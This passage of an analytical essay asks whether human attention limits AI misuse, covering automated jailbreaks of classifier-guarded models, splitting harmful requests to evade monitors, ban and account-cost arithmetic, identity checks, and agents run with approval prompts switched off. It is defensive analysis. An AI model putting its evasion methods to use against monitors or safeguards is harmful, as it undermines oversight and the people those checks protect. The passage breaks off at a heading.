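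Panfilov and colleagues predict that human testers will become less effective as models overtake them, because people's abilities stay about the same. If so, jailbreaking by hand will take more and more time, which defenses based on attention rely on. But attackers who use software can switch to a newer model, so each stronger open-weight release makes the models already in service easier to attack.

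General capability doesn't fully determine whether an attack succeeds. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their capability scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training, though the Llama 2 models among them also refused some harmless requests. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) describes attacker models with only a billion parameters that jailbroke much larger models after researchers trained them for the task.

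Choosing a weakly defended target may save an attacker more effort than any improvement in the search for a jailbreak. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak nine other models in conversations of up to ten turns. The headline success rate of 97.14% counts a request as a success if any of the 36 pairings produced the most harmful kind of answer. Across all four attackers, DeepSeek-V3 gave such answers to 90% of the 70 requests and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86% (two requests). Someone who only wants a convincing scam email can use the model that is easiest to jailbreak, so strengthening one company's safeguards increases the effort required only for tasks that models with weaker safeguards can't do.

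Some models can be jailbroken with little searching for an attack that works. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that 85% of 674 automated attacks on Meta's Llama Scout succeeded. Attacks that did not transform the prompt's text succeeded 80% of the time, so the result mostly shows how weakly that model was protected.

### Automated attacks on layered safeguards

Jailbreaks are harder to search for in a system guarded by several classifiers than in a model alone, because a failed attempt may reveal nothing about how to improve the next one.

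*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a layered defense built from open-weight models, with an input classifier and an output classifier. An existing attack that rephrases requests persuasively failed on all of the most clearly harmful requests. The researchers then attacked the layers one at a time and combined the results, which raised the success rate to 71%. The classifiers were stricter than most companies could accept, wrongly refusing 15% of harmless requests.

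The UK's AI Security Institute went on to attack two commercial systems. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes a search guided only by whether the classifier flagged each query. If every attempt at a forbidden question gets flagged, the results don't show which attempts are better. The institute's program therefore began with easier, garbled versions of the question and worked toward the real one. Random attempts without this step never succeeded in a test on a simpler classifier.

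The automated search took 660,000 queries and cost $330 against the Constitutional Classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 on biology in November 2025, and took 800,000 queries and cost $210 against GPT-5's input classifier. The jailbreaks also worked on questions not used in the search. Davies and colleagues believe these are the first fully automated universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's classifiers. In the 2025 public challenge, people spent about 3,700 hours for one universal jailbreak, which would be worth $111,000 at $30 an hour. The comparison is rough because the classifier versions differed.

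The $330 excludes most of the human work. The researchers spent months developing the method and used a simple jailbreak found by a person to get past the model's own refusals. They also withheld important details and had experienced engineers try to rebuild the attack from the published description, to confirm that doing so would take substantial further research. If the research took 500 hours and was spread over 50 jailbreaks, it would add ten hours to each.

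The attack also largely avoids the drop in answer quality that other disguises tend to cause. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested it on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology prompts. Between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past the latest deployed classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their capability.

Results on newer models depend on what researchers count. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that the models resisted most automated attacks, but it collected 620 harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,315 from Opus 4.8, each confirmed by at least four of five AI judges. These results are consistent with Fable 5's record against universal jailbreaks, because each successful attack may work on only one request. The study also reports that successful attacks usually worked within one or two steps and concludes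 that another jailbreak takes little effort, but this leaves out the effort spent on failed attacks.

Older attacks can stop working on newer models. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tested attempts to hijack AI agents that use a web browser. All 140 multi-step attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 failed, as did all 40 attempts to reproduce published techniques, one of which had originally worked 98% of the time on GPT-4o. Still, 140 failures don't rule out a true success rate of about 2%, at which a program making independent attempts would succeed about once in every 50. An attack designed for the new models might also work better than an old one.

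### What still takes an attacker's time

Developers can withhold some of the feedback that a search depends on. The 71% result for STACK assumes that the attacker can tell which layer blocked a request, as was possible with Claude Opus 4. When McKenzie and colleagues developed attacks on a copycat system and tried them on the real one without first testing them there, success fell to 33%. But a service can hardly hide from users that it has refused a request, and the institute's search needed only that information.

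Banning accounts during the search is a more promising defense. The companies had agreed not to ban the institute's accounts, and Davies and colleagues expect that ordinary accounts would have been banned. If half of the 660,000 queries were flagged and the company banned each account after 100 flags, the search would use up 3,300 accounts. Setting them up by hand, at ten minutes each, would add 550 hours of human work to the $330 search. An attacker who could automate account creation or buy accounts in bulk would avoid nearly all of that work. Davies and colleagues recommend monitoring many queries together because their attack is hard to stop by judging each exchange separately.

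An attacker can also avoid bans by practicing elsewhere. The 33% result for STACK required no search against the real target. OpenAI's GPT-Red, an attacker model, practiced on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine business and then got the real business to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

Models that refuse to act as attackers are a weaker obstacle. In Scale AI's experiments, models that had been persuaded to attack sometimes refused to continue, and the researchers had to build in a way to handle this. In tests by Hagendorff and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 often withdrew after a success, citing safety, while Qwen3 235B kept revealing its strategy to the target and rarely succeeded. Refusals can interrupt a loop and bring a person back to restart it. But Panfilov and colleagues removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models, and an attacker would have to do this only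 once per model.

Checking the results may take longer than finding them. Attacker models in Scale AI's study overrated their own attempts, so the researchers used a separate judge and a second one to check the first. Nasr and colleagues also found that automatic judges can be fooled. How much this matters depends on the crime. A program can test a software exploit by running it, and a scammer can count the replies to an email. Instructions for making a weapon are much harder to check by machine, and someone who can't tell good instructions from bad may spend weeks following bad ones.

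### When defenders search first

Developers can run the same searches before release and train their models on whatever they find. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red on a scale that Wallace and colleagues call the largest documented for safety training. GPT-Red and a group of defending models trained against each other. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid successful attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting while completing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new methods, which became training material.

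Most of this training concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file so that someone else's AI agent will follow them. In scenarios from a 2025 competition, GPT-Red succeeded more often than human testers, although Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack it would miss. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a repeat of the competition setting, GPT-Red succeeded against the new model in fewer than 4% of attempts. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9% of attacks in one difficult class, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

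The defender has several advantages. It can search for jailbreaks for months before attackers get access to the model, and nobody bans its accounts. GPT-Red also often had access to the target's output probabilities, which outsiders may not get. A developer may also have a stronger attacker model than anyone outside the company, which matters if the capability gap predicts success.

These results are less informative about users who misuse a model themselves. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks that seek forbidden help, and the AI Security Institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before its launch. An attacker also needs only one kind of attack that the defenders missed. Panfilov and colleagues cite research by Howe and others which found that attackers gained more from extra computing than defenders gained from using it for this kind of training.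 OpenAI hopes instead for a cycle in which each more robust model helps to train a stronger attacker, which then makes the next model more robust.

To find out whether attackers or defenders gain more from automated red-teaming, an outside team could attack successive versions of a model with the best tools available at the time, using ordinary accounts that the developer is free to ban. The team would repeat the search after every patch and record the computing cost and human hours for each new jailbreak. Rising hours would mean that the defense was limiting attackers' attention, while a rise in computing cost alone would mean that it was only making misuse more expensive. It would also help to know what share of the jailbreaks reported by outsiders the developer had already found in its own search. A low share would suggest that attackers are searching where the developer's tools do not.

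## Monitoring, bans and the cost of a new account

An attacker who has automated everything else still has to send requests to a commercial model through an account. Every request gives the developer another chance to detect the misuse, and one detection may be enough for the developer to close the account.

### How volume exposes an attacker

Greenblatt and Shlegeris worked through an example in their Redwood Research post. Suppose someone needs 100 answers from a model to build a bioweapon, and the monitor catches only 5% of harmful queries. The attacker has a 95% chance of getting past the monitor each time, but the chance of doing so 100 times in a row is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The monitor therefore catches the attacker at some point with probability

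1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

In this example, people review the 0.1% of queries that the monitor rates most suspicious. The developer can't automatically ban every user who sets off an alarm, because an honest user who sends 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of setting off at least one. False alarms also take up reviewers' time. If one query in 100,000 were harmful, two million queries would produce about 2,000 false alarms and, on average, one real one. At two minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend about 67 hours for every harmful query they found.

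The 99.4% figure depends on the detections being independent, which they may not be. A monitor could reach the same 5% average by catching half the queries from one attacker in ten and none from the rest. It would then catch about 10% of attackers, however many queries they sent. This is realistic because someone who finds a disguise that fools the monitor will keep using it.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris hope to avoid this by combining several monitors that work differently. One might check only the model's answers, while another checks a paraphrase of the query. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would also have teams of biology and AI experts practice on a copy built from open-weight models, then try to get about 50 varied queries through.

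Even if the calculation holds for one attacker, it may not hold when many people try. If 200 people each have a 0.6% chance of escaping notice, the chance that at least one does is about 70%. For this case, Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest requiring the developer to shut down the biology service or make the monitoring much more reliable if the FBI has more than three open investigations into bioweapon attempts that used the model.

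The calculation also assumes that a banned attacker cannot return. An attacker who can open a new account under another name can continue from the query where the last account ended. On average the monitor catches five of the 100 queries, so the attacker needs five replacement accounts. At 30 minutes per account, a monitor with a 99.4% chance of catching the attacker at least once causes an average delay of two and a half hours. The post acknowledges this weakness in its plan for cybercrime, where the developer might be unable to check the identity of everyone who uses its main model.

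### What a ban costs in attention

For crimes that depend on volume, the calculation can be turned into human effort per unit. Let q be the chance that the monitor catches a harmful unit, and e the time it takes to get a new account. An account lasts for 1/q units on average, so replacing accounts adds about

q × e

to the effort per unit. At 5% detection and 30 minutes per account, that is 1.5 minutes.

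| Chance of catching each unit | Account takes 2 minutes | Account takes 30 minutes | Account takes 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 seconds | 2 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 5% | 6 seconds | 1.5 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 50% | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 4 hours |
| 95% | 1.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 7.6 hours |

Bans take up much of an attacker's time only if detection is very good or new accounts are hard to get. In the worked example based on the Cairn campaign, human time cost more than machine time only when each attempt took more than about eight minutes of a person's time. If 5% of attempts were detected, getting a new account would have to take nearly three hours to add an average of eight minutes per attempt.

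Attacks that take many requests are easier to limit. Suppose breaking into a company takes 100 requests and the monitor catches 5% of them. The attacker then needs about five new accounts per breach, which take two and a half hours to set up at half an hour each, even if the scaffold saves its progress between bans. The same monitor would add an average of only 1.5 minutes to a fraudulent email that takes one request. Monitoring should therefore work better against long intrusions by agents than against mass-produced messages, provided the attacker hasn't found a disguise that works every time.

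It also matters whether the monitor stops the harm or only leads to a ban afterward. If a single-request unit goes through before the ban, the attacker never needs more than one account per unit, so the added effort can't exceed e. If the monitor blocks the unit as well, the effort per successful unit is

e × q / (1 − q)

At 5% detection, the difference is negligible. At 95%, if each new account takes 30 minutes to set up, the attacker's effort rises from 29 minutes to nine and a half hours, because the attacker goes through 19 accounts for each success.

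Slow reviews let an attacker get more work out of each account. If a monitor has a 5% chance of flagging each unit of work, an account completes 20 units on average before it is flagged. If a reviewer then takes a day to confirm the flag and an agent completes 100 more units that day, the account yields 120 units. An account that takes the attacker 30 minutes to create then requires only 15 seconds of their time per unit. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest pausing users who have many queries waiting for review, which would prevent most of the extra units.

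Banning linked accounts together increases the attacker's effort. If one detection closes all 20 accounts that an attacker runs at once, the effort per unit rises from 1.5 minutes to 30. The attacker can avoid this by keeping the accounts separate, but that may require a different payment method and network address for each.

OpenAI uses group bans against adversarial distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers without permission to train another model. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, treats this as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on it, the company closes whole networks of accounts and has removed between thousands and tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week. The rate rose noticeably in the summer.

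These figures suggest that new accounts are easy to get. At 30 minutes each, replacing 10,000 accounts would take 5,000 hours, a week's work for 125 people. The operators probably buy accounts in bulk or create them automatically. The bans may still reduce how much material the operators collect, but they don't seem to have made accounts scarce.

Campaigns can also run for a long time before the developer stops them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to extract the hidden reasoning that models produce while working. The earliest activity was in the first week of July 2026, and OpenAI announced the disruption on September 30, so the campaign may have lasted up to 13 weeks. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with the Chinese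 developer Moonshot AI but gave no hard evidence.

### What makes an identity scarce

To raise e, a developer has to demand something that attackers can't easily produce in quantity. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed demanding computation from email senders. The sender's computer would solve a small puzzle for each message, and the recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly. With a ten-second puzzle, one machine could send at most 8,640 messages a day.

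Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) that spammers could use hijacked computers to solve proof-of-work puzzles. A puzzle hard enough to stop them would also stop many honest senders. Even without hijacked computers, proof of work would not make human attention the limit on spam, because reaching twice as many victims takes twice the computing but no more of the spammer's time.

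CAPTCHAs try to demand a person's time instead, for instance by asking the user to pick out traffic lights in a grid of photos. A market for solving them soon appeared. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama et al., 2010) studied services that passed the puzzles to workers in low-wage countries and charged about $1 per thousand. If a puzzle takes ten seconds, a thousand take almost three hours, so the workers could earn at most about 36 cents an hour.

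Software has since made even these workers less necessary. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles et al., 2023) compared 1,400 people with published results for automated solvers and found that the software was generally faster and more accurate. The Integrity Institute, an organization of people who work on online platform safety, warns that simple tasks that people can do and machines can't are getting harder to find.

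The solving services show that attackers can pay other people to complete checks. If a check takes half an hour of a worker's time and none of the attacker's, it no longer limits how many units the attacker can reach. It only adds an expense, which depends on the lowest wage someone will accept for the work. Half an hour is worth $15 to an attacker who values their time at $30 an hour, but hiring a worker at $1 an hour costs 50 cents. If each harmful unit has a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost is 2.5 cents per unit.

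Prices for fake accounts are in this range. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, from the University of Cambridge, tracks what sellers charge to verify a fake account by text message on hundreds of online platforms. Over the year to July 2025, the average was about $0.26 for a US number and $4.93 for a Japanese one. At 5% detection, these prices add 1.3 cents and 25 cents per unit. An account with an AI company may cost more, especially if it needs a working payment card, but the US price would have to rise almost 60-fold to match the $15 above.

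A banned attacker can solve another CAPTCHA, but half an hour more work won't get them past a know-your-customer check, because each person has only one legal identity and the developer will recognize it. The Integrity Institute describes banks and cloud services turning to stronger checks, such as codes sent by post or government identity documents, which resist large-scale abuse better but are expensive and intrusive.

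OpenAI has applied identity checks to organizations that want its newest models. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expects these to require a government photo ID from a permitted country and proof that the developer belongs to the organization. Forrester thinks one purpose is to tie each developer to a single organization, which would make it harder for one person to keep returning under new company names.

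The harder an identity check is to fool, the scarcer it makes identities. In 2024 the news site 404 Media got past a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check with a fake ID image from a website that charged $15 per image. If an attacker can buy another such image after each ban, a 5% chance of detection adds only 75 cents per unit to the attacker's cost on average. A check against government records or in person would be harder to fool but more trouble for honest users.

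*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes making identities scarce by having an issuer, such as a government, give each eligible person one digital credential. The holder can prove to a service that they are a real person without revealing who they are. Each service sees a different pseudonym, so services can't combine their records on the same user. The credential always produces the same pseudonym at a given service, so a banned user can't use it to return under a new one.

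The proposal relies on AI being unable to appear in person before an issuer or defeat the cryptography. Adler and colleagues recognize that people might lend, sell or lose their credentials, or obtain one from each of several issuers. A credential also shows only that an account belongs to a person, not that the person is doing the work. The holder could leave an agent running all night, so human attention limits misuse only when the service detects it and bans the account.

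Checks that limit each person to one account still make it harder for an attacker to hire people to open accounts. At a 5% detection rate, an attacker who wants 10,000 victims loses about 500 accounts and has to recruit 500 people willing to give up their own access to the service. These people resemble the money mules that Herley described, since each is useful only until the first ban. Any of them might also talk to the police. Desperate or careless people may still sell their credentials cheaply, but each can supply only one account, whereas an attacker can pay the same worker to solve many CAPTCHAs.

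### Requests that look harmless one at a time

So far q has been a fixed number, but attackers can try to lower it by dividing a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. Someone applying for remote jobs under a false identity might ask for a cover letter in one conversation and help with interview questions in another. Many honest people ask for both, so the fraud is visible only in the whole history, perhaps together with records from other accounts.

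*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tests how well attackers can get answers to refused questions by splitting them into parts, and whether a monitor that remembers past requests can detect this. The test required questions that well-guarded models refuse and that weaker, unguarded models can't answer, since otherwise an attacker would gain nothing by splitting them. About 1% of the generated questions met both conditions, leaving 50 in biology and some in cybersecurity. A small open-weight model divided each question into parts, sent them to a stronger model and combined the answers.

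GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. Splitting the questions raised this to 50.6%, compared with 18.7% for the best ordinary jailbreak tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, was about as vulnerable to an ordinary jailbreak as to splitting. The questions were multiple choice, which is much easier than carrying out a long project, and the gains in cybersecurity were smaller. The result matters for defenses that limit attention because a small model did the splitting, so the extra requests took no extra human work.

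Brown and colleagues then measured how well monitors could tell these requests from harmless ones. A monitor's score is the chance that it rates a random harmful example as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

| Monitor | Ordinary jailbreaks, without user history | Split requests, without user history | Split requests, with user history |
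|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, a small open-weight classifier | 0.71 | 0.60 | Not reported |
| Llama Guard, trained on examples of the attacks | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B, a larger general model | Not reported | 0.71 | 0.86 |

These scores don't directly give q, because a monitor is usable only if it raises few false alarms. If the suspicion scores of harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.76 means catching roughly 1.8% of harmful requests at one false alarm per 1,000 harmless ones, and 0.60 means catching roughly 0.3%. Over 100 independent requests, the chance of detection would be 84% at 0.76 and 27% at 0.60, compared with 99.4% in the earlier example. A monitor might do better on ordinary traffic, because the test's harmless requests also came from questions about dangerous biology.

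Adding user history helped the larger model most. The simplest version checks only a user's most recent requests, so an attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless ones to push the harmful ones out of view. Brown and colleagues instead kept the 30 most suspicious requests from each user's history of up to 400 and had a model evaluate them together. This took little compute and was harder to evade, but mixing in many harmless requests still caused substantially more false alarms. Even with the best score, 0.86, the monitor would rate an honest user as more suspicious than an attacker about one time in seven.

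A monitor that uses history must also link requests that come from the same person. Suppose an attacker spreads 100 requests evenly over 20 accounts. A monitor that judges each request separately will still flag about five of them, but one that uses history now has only five requests per account to work with. Whether this is practical for the attacker again depends on e, since setting up 20 accounts takes ten hours at 30 minutes each, but almost no time if the attacker buys them for 26 cents apiece.

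Brown and colleagues suggest making throwaway identities harder to get, for example by verifying payment methods. They also note that creating and switching between many accounts can leave a pattern that the service may detect. They cite Anthropic's response to the GTG-1002 espionage campaign as evidence that account bans can work against capable attackers. The attackers split intrusions into plausible requests, and Anthropic banned the accounts it identified. By then the group had broken into a handful of targets, and Anthropic did not say how many accounts it had used.

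### Vetted access for security work

Monitoring can flag people who test computer systems with permission, because their requests can look exactly like an attacker's. If a monitor flags 5% of an attacker's requests based on their content, it will also flag about 5% of a tester's, and each will have a 99.4% chance of at least one flag after 100 requests. A human reviewer who sees the same text may be no better able to tell them apart.

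Asking users to explain themselves doesn't solve this, since attackers posed as security professionals in several recorded cases. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes relying on credentials that users can't invent in a prompt. A classifier sorts the model's output into categories, and the system checks whether the user has the credentials required for that category. Everyday questions would need none, advanced virology might require confirmation from a research institution, and the system would still refuse clearly harmful requests. The proposal is not yet a full solution, because Wybitul leaves open how to verify people, where to draw the categories and how to limit false positives.

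OpenAI runs the most developed program of this kind for cybersecurity. It began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks, and later added further levels for people who could show that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Under its current name, Daybreak, it has two levels of vetted access, called Blue and Red. OpenAI's help pages set out the arrangement as of late November 2026:

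| | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Any user | Approved individuals and organizations | Approved organizations |
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

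Some safeguards remain after approval, and customers must turn on the reduced refusals for each request. They may use Daybreak only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't resell it or build it into products for their own clients. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained that model to stay within the scope a researcher sets. Organizations using GPT-6 Cyber must also send their requests from approved network addresses.

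Individuals who want Blue access have to pass a government ID check and other know-your-customer checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since October 1, 2026, they have also needed a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. The key makes it harder to steal a vetted account. After a ban, someone misusing this kind of access probably needs a different person to pass the identity check for the next account, so e is much larger than 30 minutes. Identity checks can't establish what that person intends, so OpenAI still has to look for misuse after approval.

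Vetted access also lets a developer be stricter with everyone else. In an internal OpenAI test reported by Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*, the restricted GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Without vetted access, a developer would have to refuse almost all of these requests, including legitimate ones, or make the model much more useful to attackers. But attackers can still avoid Daybreak and jailbreak the standard model from an ordinary account. A ban there costs them only the price of another account, so Daybreak's strict identity checks don't make those bans more effective.

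The gap between 95% and 1.5% also shows how much honest professionals lose if they can't get approval. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and people under 18 can't join. Independent researchers can apply for Blue but not Red, so they normally have no way to get reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some individuals' Blue access because of its own technical error. It apologized and asked them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would get their access back.

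OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for those who protect essential services. These subsidies can help a hospital or water company pay for the models, but they don't help a researcher in a country where Daybreak is unavailable.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with monitoring. A monitor that uses past requests has to store them or some record of their contents, and reviewers have to read some of them. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would remove some identifying details first, but they think users should stop expecting queries to powerful models to be private, much as they wouldn't expect emails to a contractor to be private. This can be a serious problem for security testers, whose requests may describe flaws that a client has not yet fixed. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep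 a customer's requests, so customers have to arrange that separately.

Personhood credentials could reduce the personal information involved, since a service can enforce a ban without learning anyone's name. But Greenblatt and Shlegeris want passport checks partly so that the developer can refer a would-be bioterrorist to the FBI, and a pseudonym is designed to hide the user's identity. A lasting ban without names may be enough for fraud and other crimes that depend on volume. If the developer can only ban someone who may be building a bioweapon, however, that person can try again elsewhere.

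## Limits on how long an agent runs without a person

A ban comes only after someone has noticed misuse, but a developer can also limit in advance how much every agent does before a person has to come back. Whether an attacker can remove such a limit depends mostly on where the developer puts it. The scaffold usually runs on the user's own computer, so the user can edit or delete any limit in it. A limit trained into the model lasts until someone finds a jailbreak. A limit on the servers of the company that hosts the model applies to every request, and a user can escape it only by getting another account or another provider.

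### Asking before each risky action

The most familiar limit is confirmation, in which the agent pauses for a person's approval before doing something risky. In coding agents, the request usually comes from the scaffold. Claude Code originally required approval for every file write and every command, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users who tire of the prompts can turn them all off by starting the program with a setting called "dangerously-skip-permissions", according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

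Many honest users approve nearly everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves certain commands in advance, and the rule is often broad enough to allow almost anything. Most commands are harmless, so approving most of them isn't necessarily careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work, which suggests they look harder when a question seems worth their time.

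To find out whether people read approval prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. Their detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier caught 89% of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was making the case for its classifier. Since August 2026, the classifier has approved or blocked actions by default in new sessions on several plans. After it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user makes the decisions again.

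Asking the user to confirm actions protects an honest user from an agent's mistakes, but it depends on the user sometimes saying no. An attacker wants the break-in to happen and can approve every step in advance. Anthropic's classifier never approves some actions, such as sending the user's secrets to an outside address, but the user can still run them by switching to another mode. Giving the user that choice is reasonable when the secrets are their own, but it doesn't protect the owner of a network the user is attacking.

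If attackers had to press a key to approve each command, the prompts would take up some of their time. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) describes an intrusion in which an agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity. At five seconds each, approving them would take about 67 minutes, far longer than the roughly eight minutes at which human time became the larger cost in the Cairn example. The setting that skips the prompts reduces this time to zero.

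### One instruction over Telegram

In July 2026 Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had prepared for unattended attacks in this way. The hacker mainly used Hermes Agent, an open-source scaffold, with the Chinese model DeepSeek, and gave it orders through the messaging app Telegram. Hermes has no built-in safety layer, so there were no approval prompts to remove. The hacker had also loosened the settings of three other tools. Claude Code was set to skip permissions, Qwen Code was in an approval mode called "yolo", and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had network access switched on.

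Researchers could read the logs because the agent, while carrying out a Telegram command, exposed the hacker's whole home directory to the internet. In one session in May, the agent began with Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations and tried to exploit one running a vulnerable version, but the attack needed a setting the target didn't have. The agent then gave up on Langflow, compared how widely people used ten families of software, searched published exploits and picked n8n, a program for automating office work. About 25,000 installations in China were visible from the internet. The agent sampled roughly 100 of them and found three running vulnerable versions, but the forms it needed were behind a login. It scanned more than 50 others and failed there too.

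UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from a center that helps protect Texas universities and state agencies, says the operator sent one instruction and walked away. Unit 42 more cautiously reports that it could not recover any further input. It also credits the agent with doing "hundreds of hours" of manual analysis in minutes, which seems generous for a search that checked the versions of about 40 machines. Still, the only human effort recorded for this session is a single message. The session yielded nothing, and all the hacker's confirmed successes came from manual attacks.

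Loosening the settings on the hacker's computer did not change the controls on the providers' servers. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that its systems had disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign. The hacker could still carry on with another company's model, and Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the hacker toward DeepSeek, the most permissive option.

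### Caps on steps, time and parallel agents

A cap limits how many steps an agent takes, how long it runs, or how many agents one customer can run at once. A cap set in the scaffold mainly protects honest users from unexpectedly large bills, and a hostile user can raise it. A cap on the provider's servers is harder to avoid, but the provider has to work out which requests belong to the same agent. When a run reaches its limit, the scaffold can save its notes and continue in a new run, so a cap works better when it covers all of an account's activity.

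The Cairn campaign gives some idea of what a cap on parallel agents could achieve. Its 100 or so breaches took about 2,300 agent hours over three weeks, enough to keep nearly five agents busy around the clock. If each of the 1,100 failed attempts took as long as a breach, the operator needed about 55 agents running at once. With a cap of four agents per account, one account could have breached 88 sites in that time if failures took no time, and seven if each failure took as long as a breach.

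An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when needed. A cap of four parallel sessions per account would not affect that engineer, but the Cairn operator would have needed up to 14 accounts to run 55 agents. At half an hour per account, 14 accounts would take seven hours of work, or about four minutes per breach. The cap would take much more of the attacker's time if every account required a new identity check.

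Limits on running time do less to increase the human effort an attack requires. If a provider allowed each account eight hours of agent work a day, a 23-hour intrusion would take three days, but the attacker would not have to do any more work. The attacker could use the waiting time for something else, such as opening a second account.

### Pauses that call a person back

A provider could make an agent stop after an hour and wait until someone returns. If the pause is in the scaffold, an attacker can use a short script to press "continue". A provider that enforces the pause on its own servers can require a step that is harder to automate, such as signing in again with a physical security key.

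Suppose the provider requires a sign-in with a physical key once an hour, and each sign-in takes a minute. A 23-hour intrusion would then take 23 minutes of human attention, and it would stop whenever the attacker was asleep. If one attempt in 12 succeeded and the failures ran equally long, each breach would take 4.6 hours of human time, and one person working full time could manage about 35 breaches a month. But if one sign-in restarted every agent on the account, an attacker running 50 agents would need less than half a minute per attempt, so the provider would have to require a separate sign-in for each agent. Even then, the attacker could pay someone else to sit beside the key, much as spammers pay people to solve CAPTCHAs.

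Pausing the agent until someone answers a question is a weaker limit, because a second model can confirm that the work should continue or give a plausible purpose for it. Claude Code's auto mode already uses one model to decide whether another may go ahead, and an attacker could build a similar system that always approves. Questions that only a person can answer will probably become rarer as models improve.

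### Answering a question but refusing the job

Developers can also train a model to explain a software flaw to someone who asks about it but refuse to carry out an intrusion from start to finish, and can back this up with classifiers on their servers. This seems to make jailbreaking harder, since the AI Security Institute took much longer to jailbreak Fable 5 for agent tasks than for single questions. But an attacker who can reuse the jailbreak only has to spend that extra time once.

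The refusal is also hard to apply because the model can't see what happens to its answers. A scaffold can send 100 narrow requests and run the resulting commands itself, so that no single request looks like an unattended attack. A provider might instead detect an unattended agent by its pace. According to Faisal, Unit 42 measured a median gap of 23.9 seconds between commands while a human was in control. The agent that ran 800 commands in 140 minutes had a mean gap of about ten seconds, though a median and a mean are only roughly comparable. An attacker can add delays to hide the difference, which would slow the attack without taking up anyone's time.

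### When the agent needs help

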